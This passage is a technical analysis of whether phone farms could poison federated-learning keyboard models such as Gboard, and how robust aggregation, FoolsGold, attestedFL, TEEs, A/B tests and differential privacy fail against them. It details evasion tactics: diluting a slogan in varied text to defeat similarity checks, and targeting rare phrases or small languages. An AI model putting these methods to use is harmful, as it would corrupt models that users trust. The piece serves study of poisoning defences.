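
### What would a changed suggestion be worth?

A farm's operator has to weigh steering a model against other ways to make money from the phones. By the previous section's estimate, a phrase typed once in a million words would come up about 8,900 times a day among the users of Google's Japanese model, or 267,000 times a month. If an advertiser paid $5 for every thousand appearances of its brand, the operator would earn about $1,300 a month, which is less than Doublespeed's cheapest client pays. Both the $5 price and the amount of typing behind the estimate are invented.

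Fraud can pay much better. Elizen and colleagues traced one romance scam to a link that paid the scammer for sending customers to a trading platform. They report that such platforms often pay 50 to 80 per cent of what a new customer deposits. At those rates, one victim who deposited $2,000 would earn the scammer $1,000 to $1,600, about as much as the keyboard suggestion would earn in a month.

Steering a keyboard is also an awkward service to sell. A client on TikTok can watch the view counts rise, but a client who wanted a keyboard to suggest its brand would have to wait for Google to train, test and release the model. Even if the brand then appeared, neither the client nor the farm could easily prove that the farm was responsible. If Google did not release the model, the work would have been wasted.

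This makes it unlikely that anyone would build a farm just to sell keyboard suggestions to advertisers. But an operator who already has a farm could use the phones to promote supplements during the day and contribute to a keyboard model at night. The additional cost would be low, because federated learning requires no accounts to create or warm up, and Google discards the internet addresses that farms otherwise pay to disguise. The income from steering would only have to exceed the cost of the typing. However, a farm set up to serve American advertisers would have no influence on a Portuguese model.

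Some suggestions would also be worth far more than $5 per thousand. A small change in search suggestions or rankings could send someone about to buy something to a different shop. A political campaign might value a suggestion about its opponent without expecting income from it.

Some people manipulate such systems for reasons other than money. Weckert spent more than a year preparing a single day's performance, and Connor wanted fewer cars on his street. Someone with a similar grievance or a point to make could target a language with few speakers, where a few hundred phones might be enough to produce a visible result.

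## Can the server spot or dilute a farm's contributions?

Plain averaging gives a farm influence in proportion to its share of the cohort. A server can instead use robust aggregation, a way of combining updates that is meant to limit the effect of outlying or malicious ones. Researchers designed most of these rules for "Byzantine" participants, who may send the server anything. The rules help much less against a farm phone, which sends a correctly calculated update of ordinary size.

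### Five rules and seven phones

Suppose seven phones of equal weight update the estimate of how often "tea" follows "a cup of", which again stands at 0.60. Five of them belong to honest users and send +0.13, +0.05, +0.02, −0.04 and −0.16. These average zero, so the estimate ought to stay where it is. An attacker controls the other two phones, and the server has correctly guessed that there are two. It could use any of these rules:

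- The mean is the average of all seven updates.
- The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter, here two at each end, and averages the rest.
- Krum, which comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), keeps one update and discards all the others. With n updates and f expected attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours (here three) and keeps the update with the lowest total. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives this definition and notes that n must be at least 2f + 3.
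- Norm bounding is clipping followed by averaging. If an update v is longer than a limit C, the server replaces it with v · C/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is its length. The limit here is 0.30.

The table shows the combined update under each rule for three pairs of attacking phones.

| Rule | Two altered phones send −50 | Two farm phones send −0.30 | Two farm phones send −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −14.29 | −0.086 | −0.029 |
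| Median | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Krum | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Norm bounding | −0.086 | −0.086 | −0.029 |

The altered phones badly distort the plain mean, but every other aggregation rule keeps the result within 0.09 of zero. A farm phone whose workers never type "tea" sends −0.30. The trimmed mean and Krum discard those updates too, but they would also discard the updates of two honest coffee drinkers.

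In the last column, the workers type "tea" 40 per cent of the time and the brand otherwise. Their updates now lie between those of two honest users, so there is nothing extreme to remove. The median and the trimmed mean are further from zero than the plain mean. Krum does worst because the two farm phones are each other's nearest neighbours, which gives them the lowest total, so Krum adopts the farm's update outright.

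Two phones out of seven is a far larger share than a real farm would have. In a cohort of 6,500, a handful of farm phones would barely change the result for a common phrase under any of these rules. If the model had a separate parameter for a rare phrase, nearly every phone would send zero for it, because its user had never typed the phrase. The median would then be zero whatever the farm or the few honest users who use it typed, so the model could never learn the phrase from anyone. Real models share parameters between phrases, which makes the effect less absolute, but the median and the trimmed mean protect a model largely by ignoring updates that only a minority of phones send.

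### What robust rules cost

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measured how much accuracy trimming can lose. They trained an image classifier with 16 participants and the trimmed mean, and varied the number of attackers the server prepared for. In tests with no attackers, accuracy fell from 65.6 per cent without trimming to 43.4 per cent when the server prepared for seven attackers, if the participants had very different data. It fell only from 80.2 to 77.9 per cent if they had similar data.

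Preparing for too few attackers was worse. When four attackers sent random noise and clients held very different data, the model was 11.5 per cent accurate if the server had prepared for three attackers, about as good as guessing among ten classes, and 54.6 per cent accurate if it had prepared for four. A keyboard company that suspects a farm has no good way to choose how many attackers to prepare for.

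Those attackers sent noise, which a farm cannot do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied participants who have wrong labels but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly, which is much closer to what a farm does. They trained classifiers with ten participants, one of whom had mislabelled data. When each participant held a single class of images, the plain mean gave better accuracy than any of the four robust rules they tried. When all participants had similar data, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules in one of the tests, which used a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

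Their theory explains why the diversity of the data matters. Let δ be the share of poisoned participants, A the maximum distance of a poisoned gradient from the honest average, and ξ the maximum distance of an honest one. With the plain mean, the squared error that remains after long training is at most proportional to δ²A². No rule that ignores who the participants are can guarantee an error below the order of δ² min(A², ξ²). So if poisoned gradients are no further from the honest average than the furthest honest one (A ≤ ξ), the plain mean is about as good as any such rule can be.

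That condition probably holds for a farm that mixes its slogan into ordinary text. Clipping would still be useful in case some phones are compromised, but replacing the mean with a more elaborate aggregation rule could easily make matters worse.

### Looking for phones that agree too much

The rules above look for unusual updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposes FoolsGold, which instead looks for updates that are suspiciously alike. It assumes that participants working for the same attacker push the model in the same direction, while honest users' updates differ.

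The server keeps a running total of each phone's past updates and compares each pair of totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The size of an update does not matter, since an attacker could easily change it. A phone's weight is roughly 1 minus its highest similarity to any other phone.

Suppose two farm phones have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.20 to an honest phone. To avoid penalizing the honest phone for this slight resemblance, FoolsGold multiplies its similarity to the farm phones by 0.20/0.95, which leaves 0.04. The weights are then 0.96 for the honest phone and 0.05 for each farm phone. FoolsGold rescales them so that the highest is 1, then pushes high weights up and low ones down, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a low weight by adding phones. In this example,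 the farm phones get a weight of zero.

Fung and colleagues reported that, in their largest test, FoolsGold stopped 990 fake participants from making a model read the digit 1 as a 7, even though there were only ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, failed once attackers exceeded about a third of participants. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because it looks for participants whose updates resemble each other.

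The researchers also found that enough attackers could defeat the defense by tracking how similar their updates were and holding back poisoned ones whenever the similarity rose too high. A farm cannot hold back updates, because the official app sends whatever update it has calculated, but the farm can vary its text.

In the experiments, varied data alone did not help the attackers. The data held by five attackers ranged from a single mislabelled class of images to an even mix of all ten classes with one mislabelled, and the attack always succeeded on less than 1 per cent of its targets. But a tenth of the images were mislabelled even in the most varied mix, whereas a slogan can be a much smaller share of what a phone's user types.

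Suppose each farm phone's update has two parts. One comes from the slogan and is the same on every phone. The other comes from the rest of the text, is three times as large, and is unrelated from phone to phone. The cosine similarity between two farm phones' updates is then 1²/(1² + 3²) = 0.1, which is hardly suspicious. The slogan still steers the model, because the shared parts add up across phones while the others largely cancel out.

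A long history of contributions from each phone would help the server for the same reason. If the rest of the text were new each time, the similarity would rise to 0.92 after 100 contributions. But a phone could contribute at most about seven times in Google's older Japanese training run, which would give a similarity of 0.44, and in the new system it uploads only once. The server would also have to recognise the same phone across rounds, and Gboard's attestation tokens are designed to contain no device identifier.

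Without a history, the server can compare only phones in the same round, and a round may not include two of the farm's phones. A farm of 1,100 phones would supply an average of 0.4 per round in the new Japanese run, so only about 6 per cent of rounds would contain two or more. Comparing all 17.8 million uploads would avoid this problem, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the work grows with the square of the number of participants, which here would mean comparing about 160 trillion pairs.

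Honest users who resemble each other are a more serious difficulty. Speakers of a minority dialect share words that most people never type, so their updates point the same way. FoolsGold's correction for slight resemblance would not protect them, because they are each other's closest match. FoolsGold might even penalise them more than the farm, since a dialect affects much of what its speakers type, while a slogan may take up one sentence a day. Fung and colleagues did not test such a group, but in one experiment FoolsGold penalised an honest participant as an accomplice of the attacker.

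### Checking whether a phone is really training

A server could also compare each phone's behavior with its own past behavior. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) propose a method for this, attestedFL, in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*. It checks whether a participant's model moves closer to the shared model over time, whether its successive updates become more alike, and whether it makes fewer errors than before on a small test set that the server holds. A participant that keeps sending made-up numbers should fail these checks. Despite its name, attestedFL does not use device attestation.

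One of their tests used the location records of ten smartphone users to train a model that recognises how someone is travelling. When one or two participants attacked, the first check raised the model's accuracy by an average of 41 per cent and the second by 45 per cent.

Al Mallah and colleagues designed this defence only for untargeted attacks. They note that in a targeted attack the "attackers are training", because they work towards the same goal in every round. A farm phone also trains, so it should pass all three checks if most of its text is ordinary, and its consistent slogan may even help it pass the second. In Google's new system, the server's TEEs do the training for every phone, so there is no longer any need to check whether a phone is training.

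### Why a farm can look like an honest minority

Better engineering could solve some of these problems, but a simple example shows that it cannot solve all of them. Suppose 100 people use a keyboard, and after "a cup of", ninety always type "tea" and ten always type "coffee". If the ten are a farm, the share of honest users who type "tea" is 100 per cent. If instead the ten are honest and a farm controls ten of the ninety, the share is 80 out of 90, or about 89 per cent. The server receives the same data in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 5.5 percentage points in one of them.

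El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) state the general result in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, adapting earlier work. Each of N users supplies a vector, such as an update, whose length is at most Δ. Up to f of them, fewer than half, are attackers who may supply any vector within that limit. The server does not know which users they are and wants to estimate x̄, the average of the honest vectors. No method can guarantee for all possible inputs that

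‖estimate − x̄‖² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

As in the example, the proof has N − f vectors at one extreme and f at the opposite one. Depending on who is honest, the correct average can take two values that are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any estimate misses one of them by at least half that distance.

The result depends on honest users being able to differ as much as attackers do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this is realistic for keyboards, because people complete phrases such as "my name is" and "vaccines are" differently. Collecting more text from each person would not make them agree.

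For a small farm, the unavoidable error in the model as a whole is small, as it was under the similar limit from Farhadkhani and colleagues. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a much larger figure, a squared error of about a million for a model with a trillion parameters, but they assume that updates grow longer as models get larger, which clipping prevents.

The difficulty is greater for a single phrase, because only the people who type it provide any evidence about it. By the earlier estimate, 1,100 phones could supply 98 per cent of the Japanese examples of a phrase that honest users type once in a million examples. The farm would then make up the majority of the phrase's users, so a rule that favours the majority would accept the farm's contributions and treat the honest users as outliers.

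Later work has related the unavoidable error to how much honest users differ. The most recent result is in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026), which proves a lower bound for methods that also give each user differential privacy. If f of n participants are attackers, the worst-case squared error of any such method is at least proportional to (f/n)G², plus a term for privacy, where G² measures how far honest users' gradients are from their average. The share f/n is not squared because G² is an average, which leaves room for a few very unusual honest users. The paper also gives a method that achieves this order of error for a class of well-behaved problems, so the bound cannot be improved by much. If G is zero, honest users are almost indistinguishable from each other and attackers stand out.

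*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients* proves a similar bound using supposed attackers who behave just like honest participants. Chen, Zhang and Huang define a rule as withstanding four attackers among 16 participants only if its output stays close to the average of any 12 whose updates closely agree. If 12 phones send the same update, the rule has to return that update and ignore the other four, even if those four belong to honest coffee drinkers.

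*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves its lower bound by constructing two problems that have different solutions but for which a robust rule gives the same answer. *ProDiGy* (2025) proposes a rule that handles diverse data better, but observes that malicious updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as the data becomes more diverse.

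But a farm is a weaker opponent than these theorems allow for, because it can only supply data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much replacing one honest training example can change the finished model's errors. This sensitivity limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. For convex problems, participants who poison their data raise the sensitivity by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). Participants who send arbitrary updates can raise it by more, at least when they make up a third or more of the total. A farm therefore still does damage of this kind, but less than participants who can send arbitrary updates.

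These statements all describe the worst case, so they do not show that every farm would escape detection. They also apply only to a server that judges contributions by their content alone. If the server knew which phones belonged to the same operator, it could leave them out.

### What privacy protections hide

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FoolsGold all require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes the server does not use secure aggregation.

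The 2019 system ran secure aggregation in groups of at most a few hundred phones, and as Bonawitz and colleagues explain, the server then added up the group totals without further protection. It could therefore have compared those totals and discarded an unusual one. But in a group of 300, a farm phone that sends −0.30 changes the group's average by only 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between groups.

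With a zero-knowledge proof, a phone can show that a hidden number satisfies a condition without revealing anything else about it. A server could require proof that each masked update has the right format and is no longer than the clipping limit. This would stop an altered phone that sends −50, but the farm phone's −0.30 is within the limit, so its proof would be valid. Catching the farm would require proof that the user meant what they typed, and nobody can write that condition as a formula about the update.

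TEEs give the server a better chance to spot or dilute a farm's contributions. In Google's new training system, the program that decrypts the uploads could also run FoolsGold or look for sentences that recur on suspiciously many phones, without showing anyone the text. Fung and colleagues suggested adding FoolsGold to systems with protected enclaves in 2018.

It is unclear whether Gboard or any other deployed system filters out coordinated typing in this way. Because the access policy is public, a farm might be able to study such a filter and write text that passes it. The engineers also could not read the rejected examples to find out whether they came from a farm or from ordinary users who share a regional vocabulary.

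Google is also developing protections that would rule out such filters. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which even the program inside the TEE never sees one person's data. Phones encrypt their contributions in a way that lets the server add them up and decrypt only the total. Google added this layer because researchers regularly find new weaknesses in TEEs. So far Google is using the system for statistics about Android's safety features, not for training keyboard models, but Gascón and Raykova hope to extend it to other computations. If training moved to a design like this, the server would again be unable to inspect individual contributions.

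### Testing the finished model

A company can also ignore the individual contributions and test what the model has learned. In the 2019 system, phones evaluated the model during development on examples they had kept out of training. After training, the model went through the trials on real users described earlier, which are known as A/B tests.

A farm's phones could take part in the first kind of test like any others. The examples they kept out of training would contain the same slogan, so a model that had learned it would score better on them. The system also stored only summaries of the phones' results, such as averages, and a change to one phrase would be very hard to see in those.

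Bonawitz and colleagues expected the A/B tests to reveal a model that had become worse because some groups of users were underrepresented in training, but they did not present the tests as a defence against farms. In an experiment with no defence, Fung and colleagues found that two attackers who joined ten honest participants could make a model read 96.2 per cent of 1s as 7s. Its accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. The overall average would still have dropped by about 11 percentage points because 1s make up about a tenth of all digits, but few phrases make up nearly that much of what people type on a keyboard.

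By the earlier calculation, a farm that ruined one prediction in 10,000 would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The first suggestion of Google's 2019 next-word model was correct 16.4 per cent of the time. To detect such a small fall from that level with reasonable confidence, engineers would need about 110 million predictions from each group of users. A million people who type 500 words a day would supply these in a few hours. For a phrase that accounts for one prediction in a million, the same people would have to type for about six years. (These figures assume that every prediction for the phrase used to be correct and that predictions are independent of each other. Both assumptions make the test look more sensitive than it would be.)

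Even a measurable loss could go unnoticed, because an A/B test shows the combined effect of all the changes. The 2019 model was correct 3.4 percentage points more often than the model it replaced, which was correct 13.0 per cent of the time. A gain of that size would easily hide a loss of 0.01 percentage points.

Targeted probes avoid this problem. Engineers would give the old and new models a list of phrases and compare their suggestions, looking especially for new brand names or political slogans. But the list has to include the phrase the farm chose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention an audit of YouTube in which searches for "climate change" led to scientific videos, while "climate modification" led mostly to unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only "climate change" would have found nothing wrong. The researchers consider it impossible to test more than a tiny fraction of what people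 might enter into a large AI model.

A keyboard model is small enough for a much more thorough search. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million two-word phrases, and a computer could run a model with a few million parameters on all of them. The 8 trillion three-word phrases would be much harder, but most are nonsense that nobody types. Engineers could also start with a list of brand names and search for phrases after which the model has become more likely to predict each name. Such a search might well find the farm's brand, but the result would look the same if an advertising campaign had persuaded honest users to type it.

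## Does differential privacy cap a farm's influence?

Differential privacy limits how much a single phone can change a model, but the limit loosens quickly as a farm adds phones. At 1,100 phones, it guarantees nothing. The clipping and the participation limits that Google uses to achieve the guarantee still apply to a farm of that size.

### Why a privacy guarantee limits influence

If leaving out one phone's data would hardly change the model, nobody can learn much about that phone's user from the model, and the user cannot have steered it much.

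The standard definition makes this precise. Because of the added noise, training on the same data can produce different models. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that suggest a certain brand after "a cup of". For every such set, the guarantee requires that

P(S, with the phone) ≤ e^ε · P(S, without the phone) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one phone can raise the chance that the model suggests the brand from 1 per cent to at most 2.7 per cent. The guarantee covers anything the phone might contribute, so cleverer text would not raise this limit.

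*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) bounds how much an attacker can gain by altering k training examples. The paper uses a measure, J, that is high when the trained model is far from what the attacker wants. If δ is zero, the attacker can reduce J to no less than e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, reducing J to a hundredth of that value takes at least 47 examples. With 100 examples, the theorem would allow a reduction to about 1/22,000, so it barely limits the attacker.

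Ma and colleagues' attacks worked once they altered enough examples, but had less effect than the theorem allows. Differential privacy may therefore protect a model somewhat better in practice than in theory. The same reasoning applies to k phones if the guarantee covers phones instead of examples, as it does in Gboard.

### How Gboard's training limits each phone

Google trains Gboard's language models with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). In the runs that Xu and colleagues describe, each phone clipped its update to a maximum length C. The server then added noise with a standard deviation of 7C to the sum of 6,500 updates, so the noise was much larger than anything one phone could contribute.

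DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds, so that later rounds cancel part of the noise that earlier rounds added and less of it builds up in the finished model. A simpler algorithm would add fresh noise in every round, but to get a strong guarantee that way, the server would have to choose each cohort at random from all phones, so that nobody could tell whether a given phone took part. The old system could not do this because it depended on whichever phones were charging.

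This works without random selection, but the guarantee depends on how often a phone contributes and how many rounds lie between its contributions. A timer on the phone enforced that gap in the old system, whereas the new system's training program draws up a schedule after the uploads arrive. In 2026, Daly and colleagues compared the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each.

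| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions from one device | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap between them | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise needed for the same guarantee, as a multiple of C | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system had 11.8 million uploads and could use nearly all of them once before it had to reuse any. Google chose these limits for privacy, but they also restrict how often a farm phone can influence the model.

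In the old system, the guarantee covered only what Xu and colleagues call "well-behaved" phones, which keep to the participation limits. An altered phone could ignore its timer without weakening anyone else's privacy, but the guarantee did not limit its influence. A farm phone running the official app is well-behaved in this sense, so the guarantee does limit its influence.

### How quickly the guarantee fades

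Google states these guarantees in a form called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ. The standard reference is Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. They require that, for every α above 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between the results with and without one participant is at most ρα. (Rényi divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.)

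Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, gives a simpler picture. Suppose a program publishes a total after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and one phone can change the total by at most Δ. Then

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

If k phones all push in the same direction, they can change the total by kΔ. Replacing Δ with kΔ multiplies the result by k²:

ρ for k phones = k²ρ

Bun and Steinke proved that this rule, known as group privacy, holds for every method with a guarantee of ρ. They also showed that Gaussian noise reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter general rule is possible.

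The English model that Google tested on users in 2026 had a ρ of 0.215. The table applies the rule to it. The last column gives the highest chance that k phones could produce for an outcome that had a 1 per cent chance without them. (Daly and colleagues report only the 0.215. The other figures follow from the rule and from the shape of the bell curve, which each phone can shift by at most 0.66 standard deviations.)

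| Phones | ρ for the group | A 1% chance could become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 83% |
| 10 | 21.5 | More than 99.99% |
| 1,100 | About 260,000 | Practically certain |

The guarantee limits one phone's influence reasonably well but places almost no useful limit on ten. More honest users would not help unless Google used them to lower ρ, because the rule does not depend on the number of users.

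The privacy guarantee is weaker for smaller languages. Xu and colleagues report a ρ of 1.86 for next-word prediction in European Portuguese, which allowed one phone about as much influence as three phones in the English model. With so few devices, the server had to reuse the same phones sooner and more often. A farm of a given size would also make up a larger share of such a small population, so the guarantee was weakest where the farm's share was largest.

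Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to calculate how many attackers a model's prediction can provably withstand. Let F₁ be the model's average confidence in its first choice and F₂ its average confidence in the runner-up. If δ is negligible, the first choice stays the same as long as the number of attackers is below

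K = ln(F₁ / F₂) / (2ε)

Suppose the model gives "tea" a confidence of 0.60 and no other word more than 0.01. For the English model, Bun and Steinke's conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. K is then 0.44, so the formula does not cover even one phone. The strongest Gboard guarantee that Daly and colleagues listed in their 2024 review has an ε of 0.994, which would cover two phones. A calculation tailored to Gaussian noise covers one phone for the English model and seven for the strongest guarantee. The formula would cover 1,100 phones only if ε were below 0.002.

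Xie and colleagues found similarly small numbers in their experiments. They could certify predictions against at most about four attackers for a model trained with 200 users to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Adding more noise eventually lowered that number, because the model gave its top prediction a lower probability. The certificate also applies to the average prediction over many possible training runs, which they estimated by training 1,000 models, whereas a keyboard company releases only one model.

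### What clipping still guarantees

Even when the privacy guarantee no longer holds for a group of 1,100 phones, they may still be unable to steer the model. Group privacy concerns the size of their effect relative to the noise, but to steer the model they also have to outweigh everyone else's contributions. A farm's effect can be easy to detect above the noise and still be too small to change a common suggestion.

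The English model received 32.5 million contributions over 5,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. Each phone could contribute at most three times, so a farm of 1,100 phones could supply at most 3,300 contributions, or about 0.01 per cent of the total. Clipping limits the length of each contribution to C. Under the old system's limit of eight per phone, the same farm could have supplied up to 8,800, or 0.027 per cent.

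This cap does not depend on the noise, and it weakens more slowly than the group privacy guarantee as the farm grows. Doubling the number of phones can double the number of contributions, but it quadruples the group's ρ.

The noise would barely hinder such a farm, whose main obstacle is the other 32.5 million contributions. If all 3,300 of the farm's contributions had the full length and pointed the same way, they would add up to 3,300C. Even if the noise were independent from round to round, its total in that direction would have a standard deviation of only about 365C (5.16C times the square root of 5,000). DP-FTRL correlates the noise between rounds, which makes the total smaller still. Real typing would not produce such aligned updates, but 3,300C is about nine times 365C, so the farm has some margin.

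That obstacle largely disappears for a rare phrase, as in the earlier estimates. Clipping does not restore it, because an honest user who types the phrase once uses most of the permitted update length on other text, while a farm phone can use much of it on the phrase.

The cap applies only to the updates the farm sends. An early update changes the model that honest phones then train, so its indirect effects could be larger or smaller than its share suggests. If the farm targets a common phrase, honest updates would normally push the model back.

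### How a group fares against private training

*Crowding Out The Noise* is the most direct study of this question. It extends Hardt and colleagues' theory of collective action, in which a group controls a share α of the training data, to models trained with differential privacy. It uses DP-SGD, which clips each example's effect and adds fresh noise at every training step.

The theorem measures success by how close the model gets to the group's target. Write θ₀ for the starting parameters, θ\* for the target and S for minus the distance between the model and the target after T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

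S ≥ −(1 − ηB)ᵀ · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ − (σC / b) · Γ · (√d + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

where Γ = (1 − (1 − ηB)ᵀ) / B

Here η is the learning rate, b the number of examples in the smallest batch, d the number of parameters, C the clipping limit and σ the noise as a multiple of C. B is the strength of the group's pull, which is proportional to α.

The first term shrinks as training continues and the group pulls the model towards its target. The second term, a penalty for the noise, settles after long training at a level proportional to σC/(bB), so doubling the noise doubles the penalty and doubling the group's size halves it. A looser clipping limit lets the group pull harder but also requires more noise.

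The theorem gives a minimum for the group's success, not a maximum. More noise lowers this minimum, but that alone does not prove the group will do worse. The proof also assumes that the group can see the model and adjust its data at every step, which a farm cannot do.

The experiments provide better evidence that differential privacy hinders groups. The researchers trained classifiers on résumés, handwritten digits, small photographs and records from a bank's marketing campaign. As in Hardt and colleagues' experiment, the group added a signal to its examples and gave them all the same label. The signal was the same unusual dash in the résumés, and a small patch or a faint grid in the images.

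For each dataset, they varied the group's share and trained models without privacy and with ε between 1 and 15, using three random seeds per combination. They added the signal to the test examples and measured how often the model predicted the group's label. On all four datasets, stronger privacy meant that a larger group was needed to succeed almost every time, and the same trend appeared with other clipping limits. The paper plots these group sizes but does not tabulate them, so its main finding is the direction of the effect.

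Stronger privacy also made some of the models much less accurate. The table shows their percentage accuracy on ordinary test examples, with the clipping limit set at the median size of an example's effect.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 86 | 61 | 44 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Résumés | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| Bank marketing | 82 | 82 | 80 |

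*Crowding Out The Noise* concludes that a company cannot rely on privacy to keep groups from influencing its model without making the model uncompetitive.

The general result should carry over to Gboard, where clipping and noise also weaken a group's signal and a larger group can make up for this. The group sizes do not carry over, mainly because the experiments protected single examples, while Gboard protects everything a device contributes. With per-example protection, a farm phone with 100 examples makes 100 separately clipped contributions in each pass through the data. In Gboard, it makes one each time it takes part in training, however much its user has typed. In this respect, Gboard should be harder for a farm to influence.

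The noise may hinder a farm less in Gboard than in the experiments. A farm that types the same slogan on every phone pushes the model steadily in one direction, and DP-FTRL's correlated noise interferes less with steady pushes than fresh noise does. The algorithm is designed this way because honest users' habits also push the model steadily.

The experiments' large losses of accuracy do not carry over either, because Google can spread the noise over far more participants. In Google's test of the English model, with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, although ρ was only a third of the previous model's 0.641.

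In some other systems, each participant adds noise to an update before sending it, which can make attackers harder to detect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that attackers who followed such a protocol were weaker than those who skipped it, but that defences could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. With no defence, their attack on a digit classifier succeeded 41 per cent of the time when attackers made up 7 per cent of participants, and 97 per cent when they made up 20 per cent. In the Gboard systems described here, the noise is added to the total, so it would not hide a farm phone from a filter that could see individual contributions.

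### What the protection costs small honest groups

The clipping, noise and participation limits apply in the same way regardless of why people type what they type. If 1,100 people speak a regional dialect and each has one phone, they too can supply at most 3,300 of the 32.5 million contributions. They probably influence the model less than a farm of the same size, because their dialect words are scattered among everything else they type, while the farm can repeat one phrase.

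Clipping affects some users more than others. Xu and colleagues tried a method that sets the limit at the median length of the updates. For British English it settled at about 5, which they could then use as a fixed limit. With the limit at the median, the server shortens about half of honest updates. Someone whose language differs a lot from the model's predictions is likely to produce a long update and lose more of it.

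Google would have to multiply the noise by 1,100 to protect the whole farm of 1,100 phones as well as the English model now protects one phone. Xu and colleagues observed that a model stays about as accurate if the cohort grows in proportion to the noise, but the cohort would have to grow from 6,500 to about 7.2 million. Each of the 11.8 million phones would then take part in about 3,000 of the 5,000 rounds instead of at most three, and that would require far more noise still.

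A guarantee that 1,100 farm phones cannot noticeably change the model would be undesirable even with unlimited phones and computing power, because it would also prevent the model from learning noticeably from 1,100 speakers of a dialect.

*Crowding Out The Noise* raises a related concern about people who coordinate their data because a model treats them badly. With stronger privacy, they need more participants to influence the model, so a company could use privacy as a pretext for reducing their influence. The researchers found no specific evidence that any company has done so.

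## Can a system limit influence per person instead of per phone?

A farm gains influence by adding phones. If a server gave every person the same weight, however many phones they used, a farm with 1,100 phones and 20 workers would count as only 20 contributors. The server would need a way to link phones used by the same person, which attestation does not provide.

### Why somebody has to vouch for participants

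*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the general problem. It distinguishes entities, the actual parties in a system, from identities, the names under which they appear. A server has access only to identities. To check whether two of them belong to different entities, it can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests or other participants.

A test of whether identities belong to different entities has to demand something that one entity could not do for several identities at once, such as solving a mathematical puzzle within a few seconds. The weakest honest participant must also be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's computing power can solve ρ puzzles at once and pass as ρ participants. If the test has to suit a cheap old phone, one powerful computer could pose as many phones. The server would also have to test everyone simultaneously, because otherwise the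 attacker could pass repeatedly under new names.

Relying on existing participants to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs q participants to vouch for them, an attacker with q accepted identities can use those to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority one party can always pose as many, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet.

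He also pointed out that identifying machines by keys built into their hardware relies on an authority, because somebody has to certify the keys. In device attestation, Google and Apple certify them for phones. Attestation therefore largely solves Douceur's problem for phones, but a farm with 1,100 phones still gets 1,100 identities without faking any.

Limiting influence per person would require an authority to certify people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur did not explain how an authority could ensure that each person gets exactly one identity. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive in a large system. The authority must also revoke lost and stolen identities.

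### What a phone's activity reveals

Google and Apple offer developers some information about a phone's past behaviour, which costs far less than checking people. Play Integrity can report how active a phone has been recently. According to Fingerprint (2024), a company that sells device identification, this is a level from 0 to 4 based on how often an app has requested an integrity token for the phone in the past hour. The Android Developers Blog says an unusually high number of requests could indicate automated traffic. But a farm phone doesn't need to make many requests, because in Google's older training system a phone might contribute only once every 144 hours.

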